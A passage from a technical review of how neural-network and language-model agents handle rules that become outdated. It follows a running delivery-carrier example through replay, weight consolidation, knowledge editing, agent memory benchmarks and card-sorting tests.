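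E[δ(θ_{t+1}) | s, a]² − E[δ(θ_t) | s, a]²,

and a positive value means that the agent's estimate got worse by its own standard. The remaining three levels aggregate this number:

- Update interference averages it over states and actions, for example from a replay buffer, and replaces a negative average with zero.
- Iteration interference averages update interference over one iteration, a period in which the agent holds its policy fixed and only improves its value estimates.
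- Interference across iterations is the mean of the worst tenth of the iterations, because a few bad ones can destabilise learning and an overall average would hide them.

Calculating the expected error exactly takes a lot of computation, so Liu and colleagues measure the difference between squared errors on sampled transitions before and after an update. Random outcomes inflate both errors by nearly the same amount, so most of the inflation cancels. It cancels completely if the environment is deterministic or if the agent's learning targets come from a frozen copy of its network. The measure correlated with unstable performance across a range of network designs, and algorithms that minimised it were more stable.

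After a regime change, however, the measure would count good learning as interference. If the buffer still holds records of carrier A delivering urgent parcels on time, an update that corrects the stale rule raises the error on those records. An algorithm that minimises interference would then hinder the correction. To prevent this, someone would have to remove the outdated records from the buffer before the measure is used.

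### Replay, and what happens when the old records are false

Replay prevents interference by bringing old examples back into training. The agent stores each experience in a buffer, draws a random batch from it at every training step, and updates its network on the batch. If a share ρ of the batch is old, the old error changes by about

−η [(1 − ρ)(g_old · g_new) + ρ |g_old|²].

The second term always reduces the old error, and it grows with the old error's gradient, so the correction is larger when the damage is greater. In the three-weight example, alternating between fully correcting the old prediction and fully correcting the new one shrinks the remaining error to a quarter of its previous size each round, and the weights converge to (1, 0, −1).

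In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) trained three agents to park a simulated car, first in perpendicular spaces, then in spaces at two diagonal angles, and finally parallel to the kerb, with 500,000 steps on each task. PPO, an algorithm that discards its experience after each round of updates, lost perpendicular parking as soon as the task changed. So did an agent that trained PPO inside a learned model of the environment. SAC, which keeps its last million steps in a buffer, stayed good at perpendicular parking until around step 1.25 million, when the buffer had dropped half of that task's records. When the experimenters mixed the four tasks from the start, all three agents reached about the same success rates as they did with separate training, so each had enough capacity for all four.

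The parking tasks don't contradict each other, but when a learned rule becomes false, the same buffer determines how long the agent keeps acting on it. Suppose the buffer holds the last 10,000 urgent parcels, all sent by carrier A, and the network's prediction matches their average. When carrier A gets worse, new records replace old ones one by one, and the agent keeps using carrier A until the buffer's average failure rate passes carrier B's 10%. That takes about 556 parcels in the severe version, when new records make up one eighteenth of the buffer, and 2,500 in the mild version, when they make up a quarter.

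A buffer of 200 would cut these delays to about 12 and 50 parcels, but it would also protect the customs rule for a much shorter time. The buffer's size controls both because a buffer that discards the oldest record first treats records of carrier A the same as records of customs forms. The error is temporary, since the stale records eventually leave the buffer. A buffer that keeps a sample from every period would preserve the stale records, so the contradiction would remain.

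### Elastic weight consolidation, and what it does to a false rule

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) needs no old examples. After training on the old task, the agent saves its weights, θ*, and estimates how important each one is. The estimate, called the Fisher information, is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the network's outputs with respect to that weight. It is large if a small change in the weight would change the outputs a lot. During training on the new task, the agent then minimises

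L(θ) = L_new(θ) + Σ_i (λ/2) F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²,

where F_i is the importance of weight i and λ sets the overall strength of the protection. Unimportant weights can move freely, while important ones behave as if a spring were attached to their old values. An online variant stores a single running total of importance, F_total ← γF_total + F, and the most recent weights. A value of γ below 1 lets older protection fade.

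Nolle and colleagues added the online variant of EWC to PPO in the parking tasks. They measured backward transfer, the average change in performance on each earlier task from the end of its training to the end of the whole sequence. Without EWC it was −0.904, a drop of about 90 percentage points in success on earlier tasks. The best of five EWC settings reached −0.764, still a severe loss. Making λ ten times larger didn't reduce forgetting, and it halved the benefit that earlier tasks gave to later ones, from 0.062 to 0.031. They mention that other researchers have also struggled to find settings that prevent forgetting and still let the agent learn.

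What EWC does to a false rule follows from its loss. Suppose one weight θ controls the prediction for urgent parcels by carrier A, and the predicted success rate is σ(θ), the sigmoid of that weight. At the old rate of 95%, the Fisher information is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. The agent now trains on parcels from the new regime, with average cross-entropy as its loss, until the prediction stops moving. It stops where the pull of the new data equals the pull of the spring:

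σ(θ) − p_new = λ × 0.0475 × (θ* − θ),

where p_new is carrier A's true success rate in the new regime. Solving this numerically gives the following predictions.

| Strength λ | Severe version (true rate 5%) | Mild version (true rate 75%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 75% |
| 1 | 24% | 82% |
| 10 | 80% | 93% |
| 100 | 94% | 95% |

Carrier B succeeds 90% of the time. With λ = 10, the agent drops carrier A in the severe version but keeps it in the mild one. With λ = 100, it keeps carrier A in both. More failures don't correct these errors, because the loss is an average and another thousand late parcels don't change its balance with the EWC penalty. In this respect, EWC is worse than a buffer that eventually discards its old examples. A network with many weights may be able to avoid the penalty by changing weights that mattered less before, but other rules may depend on those weights.

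Setting γ below 1 would gradually weaken EWC's protection of the stale rule, but it would weaken protection of the customs rule at the same rate. The agent also has to know when the old regime ended so that it can save θ* and compute each weight's importance, and nobody tells the delivery agent. If it consolidates late, it protects weights that have already learned from both regimes. Even with known boundaries, EWC cannot make one output give two answers to the same input, as Kessler and colleagues' digit test showed.

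### Language models and contradicting facts

An experiment with GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, compared training on facts that were merely new with training on facts that contradicted earlier ones. The experimenters first trained the model on 2,000 facts, then on 1,000 new ones that contradicted none of them. The model still answered correctly on about 93% of the old facts. When they trained only "plastic" neurons, which the model had hardly used for the old facts, it retained more than 98%.

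They then trained the model on up to 1,000 statements that contradicted the second set of facts, and tested it on the original 2,000 facts, which were unrelated to the contradictions. Each cell in the table gives the share of those original facts that the model retained, followed by the share of the contradicting facts that it learned. ROME and MEMIT are editing methods that change a fact where the model appears to store it. "Candidate" neurons are those with the largest gradients on the incoming facts.

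| Method | 10 contradicting facts | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 11% / 100% | 24% / 100% | 18% / 99% |
| 8,000 candidate neurons only | 60% / 99% | 54% / 97% | 20% / 100% |
| 8,000 plastic neurons only | 91% / 2% | 43% / 6% | 22% / 28% |
| ROME | 89% / 24% | 43% / 30% | 15% / 16% |
| MEMIT | 96% / 0% | 98% / 0% | 61% / 20% |

In every setting where the model kept at least 85% of the old facts, it learned less than a quarter of the contradicting ones. Training only the candidate neurons let the model learn nearly all of 10 or 100 contradictions while keeping more than half of the old facts, but with 1,000 contradictions it kept only 20%. Plastic neurons had protected old knowledge well against new facts, but they gave little protection once there were 100 contradictions. The larger GPT-2 XL also lost old facts, even in settings where it failed to learn the contradictions.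 GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, showed the same tendency.

Ten contradictions did more harm under ordinary fine-tuning than a thousand new facts. That effect is hard to dismiss, but contradiction was not the only difference between the two conditions. The new facts came second in the sequence and the contradictions third, so by then the model had gone through another round of training since it last saw the old facts. Ten examples are also a very narrow training set. Comparing the ten contradictions with ten new facts at the same stage would isolate the effect of contradiction.

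A possible explanation, which the experiment doesn't test, is that the weights have to move further to learn a contradiction than to learn a new fact. The network learns a new fact by raising one answer from a roughly neutral starting point, but it has to undo a confident answer before it can learn a contradiction. In the linear case, the other outputs shift in proportion to the correction, so the squared error this causes grows with the square of the correction. Reversing an answer from +1 to −1 would therefore cause four times as much squared error in the other outputs as moving it from 0 to −1.

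The experimenters also showed that a simple classifier can recognise contradictions before the model is trained on them. It sorted facts into known, new and contradictory with about 95% accuracy from the pre-trained model's activations and gradients, and with 98% from its output probabilities. For the delivery agent, such a classifier could flag that "urgent → carrier B" conflicts with what the network has learned, but it could not show which of the two rules is currently right.

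Recent work shows that larger models are also vulnerable. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, tested models with 2 to 31 billion parameters. They used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, to change facts such as the capital of France. Then they counted how many facts the model had known before but now got wrong. After a batch of 100 false updates from CounterFact, a standard set of altered facts, Qwen3.5-9B gave wrong answers for 89.9% of the facts it had known that involved none of the people, places or things in the updates. The figure for Gemma-4-31B was 76.5%.

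However, contradiction alone doesn't determine how severe the damage will be. With 100 updates from another benchmark, MQuAKE-CF, Qwen again lost 89.7% of the known facts, but Gemma lost only 9.3%. All the updates in these tests contradicted what the models knew, so the tests confirm that such updates can be destructive in current models, but they don't repeat the earlier comparison with facts that were merely new.

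Zhang and colleagues also looked at which facts were most vulnerable. They linked 432,562 verified facts into a graph and called a fact popular if many other facts had the same answer. Popular facts flipped more often than rare ones, and changing a popular fact generally caused more errors elsewhere. Name similarity had a limited effect overall. About 64% of known facts flipped for pairs of entities with nearly identical names, compared with about 35% for pairs with dissimilar names, but the near-identical pairs made up less than 1% of the total. This is consistent with the role of similarity in the linear example, because two facts with different wording can still overlap in the network's internal representation.

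They then used popular facts for a form of rehearsal, in which a penalty during the update keeps the model's output distribution on 100 chosen questions close to the original. The choice of questions made a large difference.

| Questions rehearsed | Qwen, CounterFact | Gemma, CounterFact | Qwen, MQuAKE-CF | Gemma, MQuAKE-CF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.9% | 76.5% | 89.7% | 9.3% |
| Popular facts | 72.1% | 55.7% | 41.4% | 6.2% |
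| Random facts | 76.4% | 68.5% | 48.3% | 35.1% |
| Facts similar to the updates | 79.6% | 77.7% | 50.7% | 8.2% |

Rehearsing popular facts gave the lowest loss in every column, but most known facts still flipped in both CounterFact tests. Rehearsal can also do harm, since rehearsing random facts made Gemma almost four times as bad on MQuAKE-CF as no rehearsal. The method also assumes that the rehearsed answers are still true. If the delivery agent's 100 questions included "which carrier for urgent parcels?", the penalty would preserve the outdated answer.

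Training on a new fact may not fully erase the old fact it contradicts. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) describes a test in which a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, learned wrong answers for 400 facts in each of five relations, such as countries and their capitals. The old answers were only partly overwritten and recall was inconsistent, so the model's answer can depend on how the question is worded. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers, can make the outdated answer more likely. The old and new statements share most of their words, so training on the new one may also strengthen the old one.

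Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal argued in *RL's Razor* (2025) that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning at the same level of performance on the new task. In their experiments, forgetting depended on how far the model's output distribution on the new task had moved from the original. Reinforcement learning tended to move it less because it trains the model on its own answers, which favours solutions close to its existing behaviour. Their tasks, which included mathematical reasoning and tool use, mostly added skills rather than reversing facts the model already knew.

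If a rule is reversed, that advantage could shrink or turn into a delay. When the agent has to switch from carrier A to carrier B, no solution lies close to the original. If the trained policy picks carrier B for only one urgent parcel in a hundred, the agent will rarely see B succeed until carrier A's failures have lowered its preference for A.

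## How written rules conflict in a language-model agent's memory

If the delivery agent keeps its rules as written notes, it can add "urgent → carrier B" without risk to its customs rules. But "urgent → carrier A" stays in memory, so the agent has two notes with different carriers for the same parcel.

Most language-model agents with a written memory handle rules in a similar sequence. When a task ends, the model summarises the episode into a short lesson, which the agent stores and may later merge with others. When a new task arrives, the agent retrieves the most similar lessons and adds them to the prompt. The model then acts, and the result becomes a new episode. A change in the environment can create or hide a contradiction at each of these steps.

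### Facts and rules of action

Most tests of memory under change use facts, such as a customer's address. When the customer moves, someone usually tells the agent the new address, and the agent can settle the conflict by using the newer one.

That policy works badly for a rule of action. The delivery agent sees only that a parcel is late. Carrier A was sometimes late even in the good regime, so an agent that trusted the latest lesson would drop carrier A after the first bad day. Contradictory rules can also both be right under different conditions, whereas a customer's old address is usually out of date.

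Results about facts therefore apply only partly to rules. An agent that can't pick out the current address from a list of old ones will probably also struggle with contradictory notes about carriers. Success with addresses is weaker evidence that an agent can handle rules, because the agent didn't have to work out from outcomes that anything had changed.

### From an episode to a lesson

The simplest way to write a rule is to summarise one finished episode and append the summary to memory. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) treats this as a common baseline and tests each lesson by running the agent with and without it on several groups of cases. A lesson can help with tasks close to the original but cause errors on tasks just beyond them, which the paper calls boundary harm. So improvement on the source task is not enough to justify keeping a lesson. When a lesson helps on nearby tasks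 but causes boundary harm, the experimenters inspect the failures and rewrite the lesson with an explicit condition.

The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes a related risk that a reflection on one failed run becomes a "plausible but unproven durable rule". If the delivery agent writes a lesson after every late parcel, it ends the first regime with 10 notes against carrier A, even though A delivered 190 of 200 parcels on time and was still the better choice. The notes it writes against A after the regime changes look just like those 10.

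The summary also omits how many cases it is based on. "Carrier A has been reliable" could describe 190 successes or two, so an agent that reads it later can't tell how many failures should outweigh it. For this reason, ExpeL and ACE, which distil lessons from experience, keep vote counts for those lessons. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), a test of how agents learn in unfamiliar games, suggests linking each rule to the interactions behind it so the agent can revisit the evidence. In its tests with the model Kimi K3, a memory that kept full interaction histories did better overall than methods that first distilled them into rules.

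### What repeated rewriting does to a lesson

Many agents also rewrite their stored lessons as they gain experience. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether current models do this reliably. The models received only useful experience, either problems the agent had already solved or ground-truth solutions, so bad evidence could not explain a bad memory.

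In one study, a model received the same episodes on different schedules. It summarised the whole pool at once, summarised each type of task separately, or updated its memory batch by batch, as an agent in use would have to. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, updating in batches scored 17 to 38 points below summarising the pool at once. On ScienceWorld, a set of text-based science tasks, scores peaked after about 20 updates and then declined, sometimes to below what the agent achieved with no memory. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, one method's success rate dropped from 0.64 with 8 examples to 0.20 with 128, the same rate as without memory.

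GPT-5.4 solved 19 puzzles without memory from ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers how to transform a coloured grid. It then updated its memory with the correct solutions to the same 19, one puzzle at a time, and after ten rounds its accuracy had fallen from 100% to 52.6% (10 of 19). The paper's abstract and Zhang's project page both give 54% as the failure rate. The body of the paper gives 54% as the accuracy and 46% as the failure rate, which fits the plotted figure, so the abstract appears to have the two reversed.

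Some of the decline could be due to chance, because the experimenters chose puzzles that the model had already solved, perhaps by luck. Chance can't explain most of it, though, since accuracy stayed at 100% when the model summarised all the solutions in a single pass. The drop was smaller in a wider test of 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory in at least one of ten runs. Its average accuracy fell from 58.5% to 55.1% after one round of updates and to 38.5% after ten.

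Zhang and colleagues also let four newer models manage their own memory inside a coding agent. All four improved at first and then declined. GPT-5.5, for example, scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80% and ended at 68%. Zhang and colleagues write that every model fell back to its no-memory level or below, but Claude Sonnet 5 ended at 48%, above the 40% it scored without memory.

The first of the three mechanisms they identify is misgrouping, in which the model summarises together episodes that follow different rules. One entry on the project page is about puzzles with objects inside a frame, but it also includes steps for finding an outside object of the same shape and copying its colour. Those steps come from two other families of puzzle, and no family in the test needs the combined procedure. The model often made such errors when it had to write lessons from every eight examples. When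 left to decide for itself, it stored examples of all six types, but only after seeing 568 examples.

Zhang and colleagues use "interference" for a lesson that loses its conditions and then misleads the agent on related tasks. For instance, one ScienceWorld entry lists a lighter, fire source or oven as possibly necessary for tasks that change the state of a substance, although many of those tasks require cooling. Over a sequence of 15 ScienceWorld tasks, a memory that the model consolidated across all tasks so far contained overgeneralised entries at about five times the rate of memories it built for one task at a time. A language model judged which entries were overgeneralised. For the delivery agent, this kind of rewriting could turn "urgent and depot open → carrier A" into "urgent → carrier A", which drops the condition that reconciles its two rules.

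The model overfitted when it saw only one narrow kind of task. Its performance held up on exact repeats but collapsed on simple variations. The project page's example of this looks more like another lost detail than overfitting. It is a lesson for recolouring the largest object. The first version specified maximum size, but after 50 rounds this had become a "derived per-object numeric attribute", with no record of which one.

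Zhang and colleagues tested which part of an update causes the damage by restricting what GPT-5.4 could see or change as it processed the same ARC-AGI puzzles.

| What each update could do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite stored lessons | 43.2% |
| Add lessons, with earlier ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, without rewriting | 64.0% |
| Add lessons, with earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
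| Keep raw episodes and write no lessons | 76.6% |

The paper calls rewriting the most damaging single step, but forbidding it raised accuracy by only 6.8 points. Hiding the earlier lessons as well added another 20 points. The model seems to write worse lessons when it can see its old ones. So after a regime change, an agent that reads "carrier A is reliable" while summarising a late parcel might explain away the delay, although the experiment did not test this.

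Raw episodes also did well on ALFWorld, where GPT-5.4-mini's success rate was 54% without memory, 58% to 79% with three methods that distilled lessons from the agent's own attempts, and 90% with all the episodes in the prompt. But on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated phone and web apps, ACE did better with Claude Haiku 4.5, reaching 74% compared with 70% for the best selection of raw episodes.

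In all these experiments the tasks vary but the rules of the world stay fixed, so a correct solution to a puzzle remains correct. The results therefore show that rewriting can damage a true rule, but not how agents treat a rule that has become false. They may also overstate the value of raw episodes, because the episodes in these experiments never go out of date, unlike the delivery agent's records of carrier A.

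### When old and new notes coexist

A new note often makes an old one obsolete without mentioning it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) calls this an implicit conflict. In its example, a user says he cycles to work every day, then months later says he has broken his leg. The later message doesn't mention cycling, but an assistant that suggests a cycling route the next day has failed to infer that he can't ride.

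Their benchmark has 400 such scenarios, placed in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). In some, both messages concern the same attribute, such as where the user lives. In others, a change in one attribute has a knock-on effect on another, as with the leg and the commute. Each scenario comes with three questions. One asks directly whether the old belief still holds, one assumes it does ("Since the user rides a bike every day..."), and one is an ordinary request whose right answer depends on the change. Each table cell gives the score for same-attribute conflicts, then the score for knock-on conflicts.

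| System | Direct question | False premise | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% / 9.5% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1.5% | 8.7% |
| LightMem with GPT-4o-mini | 52.5% / 21.5% | 1% / 0.5% | 23.5% / 7.5% | 17.8% |
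| CUPMEM with GPT-4o-mini | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

Gemini-3.1-pro, the strongest model in the test, nearly always recognised that a same-attribute belief was outdated when asked, but it went along with the belief in 70% of the questions that presupposed it. The delivery agent would face that kind of question if a manager wrote, "since carrier A is so reliable, book this week's urgent parcels with them".

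Chao and colleagues examined LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems they tried, to see why the old and new versions both stay in memory. When new evidence arrived, the system compared it with the three most similar stored entries, which included the outdated one in 60.5% of cases. It marked only 3.3% of those outdated entries as needing an update.

CUPMEM, their prototype, makes that judgement a separate step. For each related entry, a model decides whether to keep it, mark it as stale, replace it, or mark the current state as unknown. CUPMEM also searches areas that the change might affect, so after news of a house move it checks entries about commuting too. It answers questions from active entries and treats stale ones as history. This raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, and most of the gain came from recognising outdated beliefs and rejecting false premises.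 On ordinary requests CUPMEM scored 32% and 43%, well below Gemini-3.1-pro with no memory system.

For rules of action, the hard part would be the judgement itself. A broken leg is enough to settle whether someone can cycle, but one late parcel is weak evidence about a carrier. In the mild version of the delivery example, "keep" is a reasonable verdict on carrier A after one late parcel, but a mistake after twelve late parcels in fifty deliveries. CUPMEM would need a running count of outcomes to distinguish these cases.

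### Retrieval by resemblance

Similarity search ranks notes by how closely they match the query, regardless of whether they are still true. A question about cycling, for example, matches an old note about cycling more closely than a newer note about a broken leg. In the STALE tests, LightMem retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of the direct questions, but ranked the old evidence first for 88.2% and the new evidence first for only 5.2%.

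The delivery agent's old notes can also outnumber its new ones. Suppose it stores one note per urgent parcel, 200 from the old regime and 20 from the new, and all of them match the query equally well. If it retrieves ten, on average about nine will come from the old regime.

In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra and Mishra (2026) measured how conflicting memories affect the actions of agents that use software tools for customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. In the hardest episodes, a user sets a value in one session, such as a refund amount, revises it in another, and needs the agent to act on the new value in a later one. With GPT-4.1-mini and retrieval by similarity, agents succeeded in 37% to 70% of these episodes, depending on the domain. They succeeded in 90% to 93% with a store that overwrites old values, and in 80% to 100% with a summary that the model rewrites after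 each session. In the pilot, combining retrieval with the overwriting store worked less well than using the store alone, because retrieval brought back the old values.

Rewriting helped in these tests but did harm in those of Zhang and colleagues. The contents of the memory probably explain much of the difference. A refund amount has one current value, and a fresh summary tends to keep the latest, whereas a lesson has conditions that a fresh summary can drop. Overwriting a rule about how to act also means the agent no longer has it if the environment changes back.

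Telling a model to prefer newer notes is only a partial remedy. *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2025) introduced MemoryAgentBench, which includes numbered lists of facts in which later entries contradict earlier ones. Models are told in the prompt that newer facts have larger numbers and that the newest one counts. The best system scored 78% on questions that needed one fact and 28% on questions that needed several. The reasoning model o4-mini scored 80% on the multi-fact questions when the list was 6,000 tokens long, but 14% at 32,000. The test is harder than an ordinary update because the newer entries are false in the real world ("counterfactual"), so a model's general knowledge supports the older answer.

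Shorter notes don't solve the problem of length either. On questions about updated facts from LongMemEval, a benchmark of long conversations, GPT-5.4 scored 92% when it could see the whole conversation and 77% when it had to rely on its own notes, which were limited in size. Accuracy with such notes fell from 68% to 28% as the conversations grew 24-fold. It was still 28% when the size limit grew in proportion to the conversations, though a test of only 25 questions could have missed a modest gain. Reinforcement learning that penalised outdated answers helped a little, raising the accuracy of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, from 9.0% to 16.7% on new conversations in a single run.

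### Old values in the prompt

Once retrieval has put both notes in the prompt, the model still has to use the right one. Psychologists call it proactive interference when earlier material disturbs memory for later material, and retroactive interference when the reverse happens. Catastrophic interference in network weights is retroactive, but proactive interference is the bigger problem in a language model's prompt. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) compared the two in 39 models and found proactive interference more damaging in every one, the opposite of the usual result in people who learn word pairs. More than 97% of the wrong answers gave no sign of uncertainty.

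*Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) had introduced the basic test a year earlier. The model reads a stream of text that assigns a new value to each of 46 keys, such as "tools" or "landform", 3 to 400 times, in mixed order. It then has to give the last value of each key. Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates, and most errors were values that the stream had already replaced. Accuracy also fell when the total length of the text stayed constant, so length alone wasn't the cause. Larger models were less affected, but context window size made no significant difference. Notes in the text that marked earlier values as outdated barely helped.

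Recent models mostly handle the simple version. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Context Changes* that GPT-4o returned an old value on 32 of 36 prompts with 256 old values each, even when it could reason briefly first. GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly. The strongest models still often fail on more complicated histories. When given logs of 2,048 operations that moved items between 16 slots, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the correct current contents in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18. Nine of Opus's failures were answers cut off by the length limit. Both models answered all 40 questions correctly when they received the final state directly.

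Guo and colleagues also investigated why a model returns an old value. They trained a simple classifier to read the current value from a model's internal activity. When Qwen2.5-7B answered with an old value, the classifier still assigned the current one an average probability of 84.8%, so the model had the information but selected the wrong item. When Qwen failed, more of its attention, the weighting that determines which parts of the text influence the output, was on the old values.

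They describe the selection with a simplified one-layer model, in which the chance of copying a value equals its share of attention. If the current value has attention score s_c, the k old values have scores s_1 to s_k, and T is a temperature that controls how sharply attention favours high scores, then

P(current) / P(any old) = e^{s_c/T} / (e^{s_1/T} + … + e^{s_k/T}).

Each additional old value adds to the denominator and lowers the ratio, even if the current value's score stays the same. The delivery agent retrieved ten notes, nine for carrier A and one for carrier B. If all ten had equal scores, the model would copy B one time in ten. For the model to copy B half the time, B's score would have to exceed each of the others by T ln 9, or about 2.2T.

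Shifting attention towards the current value corrected most of these errors without retraining. In Qwen2.5-3B, for example, accuracy rose from 16% to 95%. The method needs access to the model's internals and a separate program to identify which value is current. That program can find the latest address in the conversation, but it can't determine which carrier is currently better.

### From the note to the action

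An agent may have the right note in its prompt and still not act on it. In the updated-value episodes of Mishra and Mishra, the correct value was among the retrieved notes in 55 cases, and the agent used it in 30 of them. They report this as an "ignore rate" of 45%. This is an upper bound, because their checker looks for the exact value in the agent's tool calls and can miss one that the agent has reformatted. A human reviewer disagreed with the checker on 7 of 100 cases, each time finding that the agent had used a value the checker missed. The figure also covers only one model, GPT-4.1-mini, with one kind of retrieval. In the recorded runs, old and new values often appeared side by side without dates, and the agent averaged them, asked the user or chose the old one.

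Some agents have better reasons not to act. In several episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 quoted the revised refund correctly but then asked for a supervisor to confirm it, saying that only the customer's own messages supported the new amount. The test counts this as a failure, although a shop might prefer it.

These episodes measure actions, but they change a fact rather than a rule of action. *Procedural Memory Under Change* (Cao, 2026) tested an outdated rule directly. The stored procedure for a shopping agent was to find the cheapest acceptable product in each category and add up the prices. Cao then changed the task, for instance by adding a bundle discount that made a different pair of products cheapest, at $7 instead of the $8 that following the old procedure would have cost. The agent found the $7 choice whether its prompt contained the old procedure, either of two reworded versions, or no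 memory. Across eight tasks and those four conditions, none of the 32 runs showed the errors Cao had defined in advance as signs of a stale procedure.

The result comes from one small model, Qwen3-8B, with one run per combination. Cao also distinguishes between a rule being out of date and a rule causing an error, which the larger studies tend to blur. An outdated rule may cause no errors, and an agent that has one may make errors for other reasons. In an earlier pilot, the agent paid $36.80 with either of two stored procedures and $20 with none, but follow-up tests did not establish a recurring pattern.

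Cao's prompts stated the discount in full. Guo and colleagues also stated each revised constraint in the scheduling and purchasing decisions they tested, and four reasoning models chose the best action in 88 to 95 of 96 cases. So models can set an old rule aside when the current task includes the reason. But an "urgent" label gives the delivery agent no information about the depot. *EvoArena* (2026) tests agents on successive versions of the same software environment as its interfaces, rules and workflows change, and reports that even strong agents do substantially worse in this changing environment.

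The agent's later actions also go into its memory. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes how an agent imitates a faulty record, stores the result, and so carries the error into later tasks. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) add in *More Memory, Worse Agents* that this can happen even after the original faulty rule is gone. The agent acts on a rule, summarises the resulting episodes, and arrives at the same rule again. Deleting the note "urgent → carrier A" would therefore achieve little if the agent kept drawing lessons from 200 episodes in which it had followed that note.

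Their remedy is to store only what the agent did and what resulted, and to write new guidance for each task from those records. Of the memory designs they compared, this one had the highest overall success on unseen tasks and used the fewest model calls on average. After a regime change, the new guidance would still depend on which records the agent used, since combining records from both regimes gives a misleading failure rate.

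## How agents act after a change nobody announces

Cao's shopping agent could read about the discount in its task. After an unannounced change, an agent has to judge from its failures alone whether its rule has stopped working or it has just been unlucky. Psychologists have long tested how people make this judgment, and researchers have adapted two of those tests for language models.

### Card sorting and reversal learning in people

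In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which Esta Berg and David Grant introduced in 1948, a person matches each new card to one of four key cards. The right match depends on colour, shape or number of symbols, but the person isn't told which and hears only "correct" or "incorrect". After a set number of correct matches in a row, the experimenter changes the rule without saying so. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) describes a text version for language models in which each card shares at most one attribute with any key card, so each match shows which attribute the player used.

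A perseverative error is a match by the old rule after the rule has changed. The opposite error, failure to maintain set, is abandoning a rule that still works. The delivery agent would make this error if it dropped carrier A after one late parcel in the good regime. A test needs to count both errors because reducing one can increase the other, which is the stability-plasticity trade-off.

In reversal learning, a simpler task, a player chooses repeatedly between two options, and from time to time the better option becomes the worse one. *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior* (2025) used a version in which the good option was always rewarded and the bad one never was. The first missing reward therefore proved that the options had swapped, and the best strategy was "win-stay, lose-shift", which repeats a choice after a reward and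 switches after a loss. People switched after 96% of unrewarded choices and macaques after 71%. People typically made only the one unavoidable error per reversal, while macaques took several trials to adjust.

In the probabilistic version, even the good option sometimes loses, so a loss is evidence of a change but not proof. If the good option wins 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, a loss on the originally good option is four times as likely after a swap as before it. A late parcel from carrier A is 19 times as likely after the change as before it in the severe version, and 5 times as likely in the mild one.

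### Language models at card sorting

In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a 64-round card-sorting test to 120 people and five models: GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The rule changed after eight correct matches in a row. The instructions included a warning that it could change but did not specify when, and the models had access to all their past choices and results. Four of the models made significantly more correct matches than people did, and DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as people. Models and people were equally good at keeping to a rule once they had found it.

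The same four models made more perseverative errors than other errors, while people did the reverse. A perfect player would also make more perseverative errors, so the models' pattern may mean only that they made few careless mistakes, not that they were rigid. Such a player makes one perseverative error at each change, because it has no reason to leave the old rule until it is told "incorrect". It then has two rules to choose from and picks the wrong one half the time. If every card distinguishes the three rules, this adds up to about six perseverative errors and four others over 64 rounds.

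*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) counts a response as perseverative only when the player returns to a rule that feedback has already ruled out since the last change, so the unavoidable first error after a change doesn't count. To measure failure to maintain set, it treats a rule as found after three correct matches in a row and takes the error rate on the later cards under that rule.

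Ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, played a card-matching game with cards shown as text and as images. The rule changed after five correct matches in a row. A player who needed g guesses to complete a rule scored 5/g for it, so one error followed by five correct matches earned 0.83. Eleven people averaged 0.78 without a record of their earlier moves and 0.84 with one. The best models matched or exceeded people on text, but models generally did worse with images. When weaker models worked from images, most of their errors came after they had found the right rule. They either drifted away from it or went back to one that feedback had already ruled out. Automatic notes restating the current guess and the feedback seemed to help, but even the clearest gain, on the harder image version, narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052).

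### Bandits whose better option switches

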